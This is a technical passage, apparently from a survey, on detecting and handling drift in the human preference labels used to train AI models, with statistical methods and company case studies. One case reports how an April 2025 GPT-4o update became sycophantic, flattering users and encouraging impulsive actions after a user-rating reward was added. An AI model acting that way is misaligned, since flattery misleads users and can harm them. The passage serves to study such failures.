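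Here wₖ is the share of all original answers that scored k, and sₖ is the standard error of the difference for that score. If the raters have not changed, E roughly follows a standard normal distribution. In the preference example, the team would check whether the 33.8% of bolder labels that now change is more than the share that changed when a second annotator originally judged such items.

Donoghue and Sgammato tested both approaches in 78,750 simulated conditions, with samples of 50 to 1,000 answers. The ordinary paired t-test gave far too many false alarms with balanced samples but stayed close to its intended rate when the sample matched the original proportions. The corrected tests averaged false-alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.2%, well under the usual 5%, whichever way the sample was balanced. Some versions exceeded 7.5% in a few conditions, nearly all with samples of 50 answers.

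The best corrected test detected 79% of changes on average, and nearly all of them in half of the conditions. But the simulated changes were large. The smallest change in severity was half a standard deviation of answer quality, which would raise a share of 60% to about 73% on a typical yes/no item. With the same number of answers, the test would detect a six-point shift much less often. Donoghue and colleagues also considered reweighting the sample to the original proportions, which corrects the statistic's expected value but does not guarantee the right false-alarm rate.

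### A model of each rater's severity

Rescoring shows whether the group has changed. To follow individuals, psychometricians often fit a model that separates the quality of the work from the severity of the rater. In the version that Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, developed, the odds that a rater gives an answer score k instead of k − 1 satisfy

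ln(odds) = 1.7 × (θ − βₜ − dₖ)

where θ is the examinee's ability, βₜ is the rater's severity in period t and dₖ is how reluctant that rater is to take the step up to score k. If severity rises by 0.2, the odds of each higher score fall by 29%.

Older models estimate a rater's severity separately for each period. Uto instead assumes that severity in period t, βₜ, comes from a normal distribution centred on the previous period's severity, βₜ₋₁, with a standard deviation σ that differs between raters. A larger σ means that the rater's severity tends to change more from one period to the next. Uto reports that linking the periods gives more accurate estimates, and cites several earlier studies in which raters who drifted tended to do so gradually.

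This model is closely related to smooth forgetting. A standard result from control theory is that, for a quantity that moves in random steps, the best running estimate eventually becomes a discounted average of the noisy measurements. For example, if one session's scores determine a rater's severity to within about 0.3 and σ is 0.135, the median under Uto's default setting, the latest session should get 36% of the weight and each earlier session 64% of the weight of the one after it. If σ is 0.5, the latest session should get 78%. Fitting the model to the data therefore gives each rater a separate discount factor, whereas NS-DPO uses the same one for everybody.

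A sudden change fits the model less well. The normal distribution makes very large steps improbable, so the model will tend to spread a jump over neighbouring periods. A large σ also doesn't distinguish a rater who changed abruptly once from one who varied throughout.

Two features of AI feedback limit how well Uto's model applies to it. First, the model assumes that examinees have the same average ability in every period, whereas AI models improve from one round of training to the next. Without anchor items, this improvement would appear in the model as greater leniency among raters. Second, a rater's general severity cancels out in a pairwise comparison, but the weight the rater gives to particular qualities, such as caution or length, can drift. A team could apply Uto's chain of periods to those weights instead, for instance by adding a term bₜ × (caution of answer A − caution of answer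 B) to the Bradley-Terry lead. Nobody knows whether these weights drift as much as examiners' strictness does, so the evidence of drift in strictness is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

### People who label data for AI

Crowd workers who label images can be very stable. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examined nine million annotations made over three to nine months by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

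| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing part of an image | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

Hata and colleagues measured each worker's accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, which could hide a drift that everyone shared. To check for this, they sent 15,000 items to new voters after six months. The new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time. Workers' average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points.

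In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied the quality threshold for accepting work. Workers did not adjust the quality of their work to the threshold, but those who fell short of a high threshold often left. A stricter acceptance rule can therefore change the average label without changing any individual's judgment.

These results apply less well to comparisons of chatbot replies, which often have no right answer. Mechanical Turk workers can also stop when they get tired, which an annotator with a weekly quota may not be able to do. The 100-task minimum also excludes anyone who quit early.

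Attention checks may not catch the few workers whose accuracy declines sharply, because a tired annotator can still pass a check with an obvious answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* reports nine annotators in CIFAR-10H who passed such checks but lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the two halves of their sessions. A worker with constant 90% accuracy would show such a drop by chance in about one in 150 sessions, so chance may explain some of the nine in a dataset of this size.

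The same paper cites a larger change among 197 radiologists at a workshop on reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Reading mammograms is harder than labelling small pictures of cats and lorries, and is probably closer in difficulty to checking a long AI answer for errors.

### A decline in agreement

Drift can also appear as growing disagreement. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three native Setswana-speaking students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in a training batch and seven later batches. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. On this scale, 0 means the students agree as often as they would by picking among the five labels at random, and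 100 means they always agree. Two students therefore gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh.

More than half of the fall in agreement, 17.8 points, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Agreement across the whole dataset was still 76, which is conventionally considered excellent, so a team that calculated it only once, at the end, would have missed the decline. A detector that monitored the share of negative labels might also have missed it, because two annotators can disagree more often without changing that share. Agreement needs separate monitoring, which requires several people to judge some of the same items.

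The decline in agreement is clearer than its cause. The length and language of the tweets made almost no difference. Annotators worked faster over time, but most of the acceleration came before agreement collapsed. Two of the three annotators also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. This evidence is weak because average runs rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, while labels in random order with the dataset's overall proportions would give runs of about 1.6.

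The time between the three students' labels for a tweet was the best predictor of their agreement. Kappa was 98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 65 for those with more than a day between the first and last label. The gaps grew in later batches, as coursework deadlines and exams approached. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that academic pressure led the students to spread out their work.

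Another possible explanation is that the students talked to each other. Three people who reach the same tweet within a minute and almost always agree may be sitting together, even if the software hides their labels from each other. In that case, the early agreement was inflated, and the later batches show how much independent annotators disagree. Timestamps alone can't show whether the students got tired, which would make the early labels better, or conferred, which would make the later ones more trustworthy.

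Hidden repeats offer a more direct check on individual raters. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, asked two researchers to mark which of 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers annoyed them. Annoyance is a matter of taste, so this task is closer to preference labelling than image labelling is. In each of two batches, 40 items from early in an annotator's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers as anchor items.

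Forty repeats can reveal only large changes, though. At least six of the 40 labels would have to change, all in the same direction, for a standard test to detect drift at the 5% level. The repeats also compare early and late labels within a batch, so they can't detect a jump between batches. Such a jump was possible because the annotators labelled the second batch after analysing the first, and one reported becoming better at noticing some uses as a result. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore recalculated their results within each batch. Measuring the jump itself would require repeating items from the first batch in the second.

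### When the mix of cases changes

People's judgment of an item can depend on the other items they see. Psychologists describe this with sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they call an item a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, reviews two opposite ways the criterion can move when targets become rare.

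In visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage, people become more reluctant to report a target when targets become rarer. This can raise the share of targets they miss from 10% to 30% or 40%, although their ability to tell targets from other items barely changes. Professional radiologists and security officers show much the same pattern as novices. But Levari and colleagues (2018) found the reverse when people sorted items one at a time into categories along a continuous scale, without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items that they would previously have left out.

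Which effect appears seems to depend on feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues, a later experiment with a similar sorting task produced widening when people received no feedback, but it produced the usual reluctance when they learned after each answer whether it was correct. This is likely because people learn from feedback how rare the targets are. In search tasks such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed the reluctance but did not reliably produce widening.

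This matters for safety labels because harmful answers become rarer as a model improves. In the invented figures below, 20% of answers are harmful in January. That month, annotators flag 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. By June, only 5% of answers are harmful.

| Annotators' criterion in June | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Share of all answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
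| Unchanged | 90% | 5% | 9% |
| More reluctant to flag | 65% | 2% | 5% |
| Quicker to flag | 95% | 10% | 14% |

In January the annotators flagged 22% of answers. The model improved by the same amount in all three rows, but the measured improvement ranges from 8 to 17 percentage points. Most preference annotators never learn whether a judgment was "correct", which makes the widening effect more likely. A vendor that inserts test questions and reports the results to its annotators could cause the opposite effect.

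Anchor items do not fully solve this problem. Annotators who have become quicker to flag answers will also flag more of the anchor items, even though the items, the guidelines and people's values have not changed. To test for this, a team can ask some annotators to judge the anchor items among a mix of answers like January's and others to judge them among a mix like June's. As a related precaution, Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers, whose uses of the phrase rarely annoyed anyone, in their second batch, citing Levari's result.

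Choosing the better of two answers should be less vulnerable to this effect, because no category becomes rare. But the effect could still change the criteria annotators use to choose. An annotator who starts to see mildly risky answers as harmful will choose the cautious answer more often.

### Inconsistent annotators and the effect of removing them

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistent scoring is by comparing the scores one person gave to similar items in each of two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 pairs. The rate for the median annotator was higher, at 56%, presumably because a few consistent people supplied many of the pairs. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 281 observations compared one person's scores for two prompts that meant the same thing in different words,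 and the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of them. One person gave a score of 100 to one request for help in defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Anchor items should therefore be repeated word for word.

In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent annotators shifts the average harm rating. If their inconsistency were pure noise, removing them would only make the average more precise. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the figure is the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

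Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to differ by 15 points and will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a team can't use those traits to screen for consistency when hiring and would need to measure it with repeated items.

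An effect this large could still be mistaken for a change in preferences. Suppose a vendor tightens its quality checks halfway through a project and dismisses its less consistent annotators. Average harm ratings could jump by several points in a week, and a change-point detector would correctly report an abrupt shift, even though none of the remaining annotators had changed their minds and the model's users still wanted the same things. This finding applies to AI feedback more directly than the findings about essays or images, because the ratings come from datasets built for alignment, although they are scores and not choices between answers.

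### Strain among annotators

None of these studies measured psychological strain, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose as the cause of lasting bias. In their mixture model, some labels come from people in their ordinary state and the rest from people under strain. The average then moves by the share of strained labels multiplied by the effect of strain. If strain raised the rate at which people prefer the cautious answer from 60% to 70%, and 20% of labels came from people under strain, the overall rate would be 62%.

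They state five testable predictions and propose an audit that would check trained models for the response pattern they expect strain to produce. Even a positive result would not show where the pattern came from. *It's Up to Interpretation* tests a related idea with language models in place of annotators. Models simulating different emotional states gave different preferences, and standard measures of agreement could not distinguish these differences from random noise. The behavior of models simulating emotions is weak evidence of how tired or distressed people choose.

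Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recognise that data on individual annotators would make the hypothesis far easier to test. In the example above, a team with only pooled labels would need about 9,300 from a period without strain and another 9,300 from a period with it to detect the two-point difference reliably. If the team knew which labels came from people under strain, it could compare 70% with 60% directly, and about 350 independent labels of each kind would be enough.

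## Shifts reported in commercial feedback pipelines

Companies publish little about the human feedback that trains their commercial models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no details of how Meta used its preference data in its work after Llama 2. This slightly understates Meta's disclosure, because the Llama 3 paper describes which batches went into which stage of training. However, neither the Llama 2 paper nor the Llama 3 paper reports a test for changes in how annotators judged.

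The five cases below come from company statements, news reports and leaked documents, none of which include dated labels. Any claim about what smooth forgetting or a change-point detector would have done in these cases is therefore an inference. Several things also usually changed at once.

### Companies that left Scale AI

Scale AI is a data-labelling company whose customers included Google, OpenAI and Meta. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive. The deal raised concerns that Meta could learn about its rivals' models through the labelling work Scale did for them.

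Of the companies reported to be leaving or pulling back from Scale AI, only OpenAI confirmed it at the time. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that a spokesperson confirmed the departure within days of Scale's deal with Meta. Fortune (2025) relayed reports that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and had talked to Scale's competitors, and that Microsoft and xAI were looking to pull back.

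OpenAI's data probably changed gradually, even though the news was sudden. The spokesperson told Metz that the wind-down had started before Meta's investment. Over the previous six to 12 months, OpenAI had concluded that its models that reason and carry out tasks needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. It relied increasingly on newer vendors such as Mercor, which recruits experts. The tasks and the annotators were therefore changing together, and even someone with access to the labels would have struggled to separate their effects.

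Nobody has published a measurement of the effect on the data. The spokesperson said that Scale supplied a small fraction of OpenAI's data, so the overall effect was probably small. Suppose a vendor supplies 10% of a team's labels, and its replacement's annotators favour the cautious answer 66% of the time instead of 60%. The share across all labels rises only to 60.6%. A before-and-after test on the pooled labels would need about 104,000 labels from each period to detect this reliably, and a CUSUM tuned to 66% would still drift downwards on average. If the team records each label's vendor, it can compare about 1,010 labels from the old vendor with 1,010 from the new one. Collecting these takes about 10,000 labels in total from each period.

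Smooth forgetting would phase out the old vendor's labels even if nobody noticed the change. With γ = 0.999, the ordinary sampling error is 1.1 points, so a shift of 0.6 of a point would make little difference to the overall estimate. But the pooled estimate could hide a larger shift on medical questions. Scale had been recruiting nurses and people with doctorates, and a vendor like that might supply most of a company's medical labels, in which case a six-point shift would affect nearly all the evidence on those questions.

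Google's case could have been different, because if a company moves most of its labelling to new vendors within a few weeks, the pooled share could jump by nearly the full six points. A well-tuned CUSUM would then raise an alarm after roughly 750 labels.

### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains with unusual frankness how this happened.

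OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably amplified the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This early assessment does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

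A small shift in the balance between signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the user ratings score the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the user ratings have weight w and the primary signal 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

0.5 × (1 − w) − 1 × w = 0.5 − 1.5w

The table applies the exact solution behind DPO, with β = 0.1. The weights are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.

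| Weight of user ratings | Frank answer's lead | Training multiplies the odds of the frank answer by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 148 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 33 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 40% | −0.10 | 0.37 |

The shift was abrupt, but it could have happened without any annotator or user judging differently, because the change was in whose judgments counted and by how much. Forgetting, which discounts feedback by age, would not have helped. If the team weighted the two signals separately, the discount would not alter the balance between them. Pooling them would give the newly added ratings more weight, since they would be among the most recent data. A detector run on the annotators' comparisons would have had no change to flag.

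A detector on the user ratings might have made things worse, because more data would only have made OpenAI more confident in a measure that rewarded the fault. Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which some users received the new model while others kept the old one. This was better than a detector because both groups gave ratings over the same period and there was no unknown date to search for. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

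The offline evaluations also looked good, but none that OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Even a small test, with about 200 answers from each version to a fixed set of prompts, would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of flattering answers from 10% to 20%.

The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model, which it later described as the wrong call. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI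 has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta's 2023 account of Llama 2 remains one of the more detailed public records of preference data collected over time. Annotators chose the better of two answers and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Over 14 weekly batches, the lowest rating became much more common and the highest became less common. *Llama 2* attributes this shift to each version of the model giving better answers than the last, so that annotators increasingly had to choose between two good ones.

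That explanation is plausible, but during the same weeks Meta also added annotators, the existing ones became more practised, and the conversations grew longer. An annotator who gradually became more reluctant to call anything "significantly better" would produce the same trend. Meta could have told these explanations apart by mixing pairs from the first batch into later batches as anchor items.

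The trend also affects any monitor that relies on the reward model's accuracy. The second column below shows how often Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the annotators for each rating, as reported by Meta. The two mixes of ratings are invented.

| Annotator's rating | Reward model's accuracy | Share of an early batch | Share of a late batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
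| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 35% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | | 67.9% | 62.7% |

Overall accuracy falls by five points even though the reward model and people's judgments of each pair stay the same. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. With samples of that size, comparing the early batch with the late one would detect the fall about 70% of the time. Comparing each batch with the previous one would almost always miss it, because accuracy would fall by only about 0.4 points a week. Even a correct alarm would be a poor reason to restart, because the old labels would still be accurate judgments of the old answers.

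According to *Llama 2*, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on answers from the latest version of the language model, so Meta collected new comparisons before each round of training. But it also kept its older comparisons and mixed in public datasets, and observed no harm from them.

A method that discounts older labels would have had to do so very slowly to suit a dataset this large. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, or roughly 100,000 per batch, so even a discount factor (γ) of 0.99999 per label would give an effective sample of only about two batches.

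Meta tried something like a sliding window at another stage of training, in which the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on those. At first, each version trained only on answers from the version just before it. The third version improved overall but became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says solved the problem, though it gives no figures. These were a model's answers, not human labels, but the same thing could happen with labels. A recent batch may contain few poems, so a team that discards older batches could lose the labels that show what people liked about poems.

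### Contractors who used AI

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to describe contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. They rate and criticise the replies and check them for sycophancy. The following week, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), he reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do this kind of work. Two of the contractors he interviewed worked for Mercor, which said it prohibits this and immediately removes anyone it catches.

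Human reviewers look for signs that contractors are using chatbots, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. An internal document instructs them to judge the overall pattern and forbids AI-detection software as unreliable. Most of these clues depend on written comments, so a contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on that answer leaves no wording or punctuation to examine. Speed is a weak clue by itself, because people also get faster with practice.

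The scale of the problem is unknown. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI, but Cox doesn't report rates or the effect on the data. Each contractor may have started using AI abruptly, but the change would probably look gradual across more than ten thousand contractors, the number one internal document gives for some projects.

Working conditions may contribute to workers' use of chatbots, though this is a guess. In a survey of 160 US data workers for the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short. One dismissed contractor told Cox of needing "a little boost".

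Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Such people would be hard to detect from pooled labels. If 10% of annotators began to choose at random, the share favouring the cautious answer would fall from 60% to 59%, and a before-and-after test would need about 37,800 labels from each period to detect the change. If they instead chose the answer they liked less, the share would fall to 58%, and the test would need about 9,500 labels from each period.

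Checking individuals takes far less data. Ouyang and colleagues found that two annotators normally agree about 73% of the time. Someone who chooses at random agrees with a colleague only 50% of the time. A test can detect this difference four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, using about 32 items that a colleague has also judged. With 10,000 contractors, however, that test would wrongly flag about 250 honest people for low agreement. A threshold that wrongly flags only about one in 10,000 needs about 80 shared items per person.

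This check would probably miss the contractors who copied a chatbot. A chatbot may agree with a typical person about as often as another person does, and two contractors who copy the same chatbot will almost always agree with each other. If a fifth of annotators copied the same one, average agreement could rise by about one percentage point, which a manager might mistake for better work. A more promising check is to have popular chatbots judge the same items and look for annotators who match one of them nearly every time. This works only if the team includes the right chatbot, and a close match is enough reason to talk to an annotator but not to dismiss them.

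If annotators' use of AI is growing, smooth forgetting would be the wrong response because it favours the most recent labels. A restart would have the same flaw and would also discard the work of thousands of honest annotators. It is better to delete the labels of the annotators who use AI, which is possible only if the pipeline records who gave each label.

### The revised Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it intended to use the document as guidelines for the researchers and AI trainers who work on RLHF. A revision could therefore change which responses annotators have to prefer.

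OpenAI published a large revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revision also dropped most of the rules about style.

The effect of the 29 October change to OpenAI's Model Spec on annotators' instructions is not public. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) called the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and said that it doesn't cover the whole training process or every internal policy. Training may also lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. Annotators may have received new instructions before, on or after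 29 October, or not at all, so outsiders cannot tell from the abrupt change in the document whether the labels changed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The new version dropped the sections on loving humanity and being curious, and moved a rule about side effects to a lower level of authority. If annotators' instructions changed in the same way, most of their judgments would probably stay the same, but those about tone and personality might shift noticeably.

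A detector that pools all labels is poorly suited to a guideline change that affects only some prompts. Suppose new guidelines affect 10% of prompts and raise the share of labels favouring one type of answer on those prompts from 60% to 80%. The pooled share rises by only two points, and a before-and-after test needs about 9,300 labels from each period to detect the change. Within the affected prompts, about 80 labels from each period are enough. Because the team wrote the guidelines, it can identify those prompts in advance, collect new labels for them, and keep the other 90% of its data at full weight. Smooth forgetting would reduce the weight of good labels on unrelated questions, and a restart would discard them.

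An alarm can also show that a deliberate change has taken effect. A team that has just told annotators to care less about style should expect their choices to shift. If the labels stay the same, the annotators may not have read or understood the new guidelines.

### Overlap periods between vendors

In three of the five cases, someone inside the company could have known the date of the change beforehand. OpenAI decided when to send less work to Scale, when to add user ratings and when to revise its Spec. According to Lambert, vendor contracts also take planning, because the buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions and have to schedule work in busy fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

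A team that knows when it will change vendors can arrange an overlap period, when both vendors judge the same items under the same instructions. Any difference in their labels then cannot be due to the prompts, the answers or the week. The table shows how many labels from the new vendor each method needs to detect a rise from 60% to 66%, if all the labels are independent.

| Method | Labels from the new vendor | False alarms when nothing has changed |
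|---|---|---|
| Overlap: both vendors judge the same items | 590 | 5% chance in one test |
| Before-and-after test with different items | 1,010 | 5% chance in one test |
| CUSUM that knows both shares | 750 on average | One per 100,000 labels |
| GLR test that knows neither the shares nor the date | 2,900 on average | At most a 5% chance, however long it runs |

The comparison is rough because the first two rows are for a power of 80% and the last two are average delays. A real team would rarely know both shares, so the GLR test better represents a detector the team could use. It needs about five times as many labels as the overlap. The overlap also produces a result before any of the new vendor's labels enter training.

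The number of annotators matters as much as the number of items. Suppose the rate at which annotators favour the cautious answer varies between them with a standard deviation of five points, as in the earlier example of clustered labels. With few annotators, the vendors' results may then differ simply because of who took part. The next table shows the power to detect the six-point difference when 590 shared items are divided among different numbers of annotators.

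| Annotators at each vendor | Power |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 100 | 76% |

With only five annotators at each vendor, even an unlimited number of items would not raise statistical power above about 48%. A team with a fixed budget should therefore spread the shared items over as many annotators as it can.

Two vendors can have equal shares and still judge differently. The new annotators might be more cautious about medicine and less cautious about travel, so that the differences cancel. To check for this, a second annotator at the old vendor can also judge some of the shared items. If two annotators at the old vendor agree on 73% of items, but an annotator from the old vendor and one from the new vendor agree on only 65%, the vendors differ in a way that the overall share doesn't show.

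When the overlap does reveal a steady difference, the team need not forget the old vendor's labels. It can add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons from the new vendor, so that the lead of answer A over answer B becomes

r(A) − r(B) + b × (caution of A − caution of B)

In the running example, b would be about 0.26 for two answers that differ by one unit of caution. The reward model can then learn from both vendors' labels at full weight. The team still has to decide which vendor's level of caution it wants, and it cannot determine that from the data.

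Lambert describes the first weeks of a contract as a period of calibration. An overlap between the old and new vendors in the first week would therefore capture the new vendor's least typical work, so it is worth repeating once the work has settled down. That requires the old contract to run for several more weeks. A company that cuts off a vendor within days, as some might after a rival invests in it, can only ask the new vendor to judge items that the old one labelled earlier. The items are still the same, but a difference could then come from either the change of vendor or the time between the two sets of labels.

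## Deciding when a person should review a shift

A team can use an overlap period to measure how far two vendors differ, but someone still has to choose which one the model should follow. Smooth forgetting and automatic restarts make that choice by default, by favouring the newest labels. A team that wants a person to decide needs a rule for when to request a review. The rule has to work for both abrupt and gradual shifts without triggering so many reviews that people start to ignore them.

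### Four triggers for a review

A known event, such as a new vendor or new guidelines, is the simplest trigger for a review because the team can plan a before-and-after test in advance. In *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) collected advice from a workshop of more than 30 annotation managers at Bloomberg. They recommend dating every change to the guidelines. They also distinguish "updates", which clarify the guidelines and leave old labels valid, from "modifications", which contradict earlier guidance and may invalidate old labels, and they recommend that everyone responsible for the project approve a modification. This trigger is little help with gradual shifts, which usually have no start date.

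A detector's alarm covers abrupt shifts that nobody expected. It comes much later for gradual ones, as the table below shows.

Detecting slow drift requires measuring total movement from a fixed, dated reference. The team keeps a set of anchor items with their original labels and has annotators judge them again at regular intervals, for example every 10,000 labels. It starts a review if the share of items given a particular label has moved too far from the original share. With 590 items and the usual 73% agreement between annotators, the standard error of the movement is about 2.1 percentage points, so a limit of 4.2 points gives a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. If the true shift is six points, the measured movement exceeds the limit four times out of five, whether the shift took one day or one year. The checks add about 6% to the labelling, but an abrupt shift just after one check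 can go unnoticed until the next.

The last trigger is any movement on a short list of safety-critical questions, but "any movement" needs a definition because annotators make mistakes. If the list has 50 questions on which 98% of labels favour refusing to help, and one dissenting label is enough to start a review, 64% of rounds with one annotator per question would start one when nothing had changed. This falls to 6% if three annotators judge each question independently and a review starts only when a majority dissents on at least one question. Each such round requires 150 labels, and about 60% of rounds would start a review if support for refusing dropped to 92%. Small changes are easier to detect on lopsided questions. The fall from 98% to 92% gives a D, the evidence per label, of about 0.053, seven times the D for a rise from 60% to 66%.

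| Trigger | Jump from 60% to 66% | Same rise over 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Known event | About 1,010 labels after the date, four times out of five, if the team has a record of the event | Usually no event to act on |
| Detector's alarm | About 750 labels (CUSUM) to 2,900 (GLR) | About 6,000 labels (CUSUM) to 11,400 (GLR), or never if the baseline moves |
| Movement from a dated reference | At the next check, four times out of five | At the first check after the rise ends, four times out of five |
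| Safety-critical list | Only if the shift affects the listed questions | The same, once the movement is large enough |

No trigger covers every cause, but the known-event and dated-reference triggers together cover most of those described so far, and both take little effort. The detector helps catch unexpected shifts, and it is the only one of the four triggers whose threshold depends heavily on how often the team can tolerate a false alarm.

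### Choosing the threshold from costs

Suppose a review costs c, an unnoticed shift costs L for every label that arrives before the alarm, and shifts occur at a rate of λ per label. Let T be the time between false alarms. The false-alarm rate is 1/T, as Xie and colleagues define it, so false alarms cost c/T per label. Each real shift costs L times the delay, which is about ln(T)/D. The total cost per label is

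c/T + λL × ln(T)/D

A longer T means fewer wasted reviews but longer delays. Setting the derivative to zero gives −c/T² + λL/(DT) = 0, and therefore

T = cD/(λL)

The cost of reviewing real shifts does not appear because it is the same for every T.

Suppose c is $5,000, with about $1,500 for rejudging 590 anchor items and $3,500 for four days of an engineer's time. Suppose also that L is $20 and one shift occurs per 50,000 labels. With D at 0.00765 for the six-point jump, the best T is 5,000 × 0.00765 / (20/50,000), or about 96,000 labels. The next table shows the effect of setting T wrong by a factor of ten. It uses the more realistic delay of about 750 labels at the best T, roughly half the first-order figure. The two delays differ by nearly the same amount at every T, so using the more realistic one does not change which T is best.

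| Time between false alarms | Cost of false alarms per 100,000 labels | Cost of delay per 100,000 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 labels | $52,000 | $18,000 | $70,000 |
| 96,000 labels | $5,200 | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| 960,000 labels | $500 | $42,000 | $43,000 |

Raising alarms ten times too often doubles the total cost, while raising them ten times too rarely increases it by about a fifth. A team unsure of its inputs should therefore lean towards fewer alarms, at least for ordinary questions.

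The team would have to guess most of the inputs. It can learn c from its first few reviews, and D follows from the smallest shift it wants to catch. Its records give a rough value for λ, but that value will be too low because the records omit unnoticed shifts. L is the hardest to estimate because it includes harm to users as well as wasted labels. If the harm grows with the square of the shift's size, as D roughly does, D/L stays constant and the same threshold works for small and large shifts.

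For a safety-critical question, L might be a thousand times larger, which gives a T of about 96 labels. The formula's approximations break down at that point, but the result supports checking such questions almost constantly. The formula also does not suit gradual shifts, which do little harm and provide little evidence at first. For those, the interval between anchor checks matters more than the detector's threshold.

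### How people handle alarms

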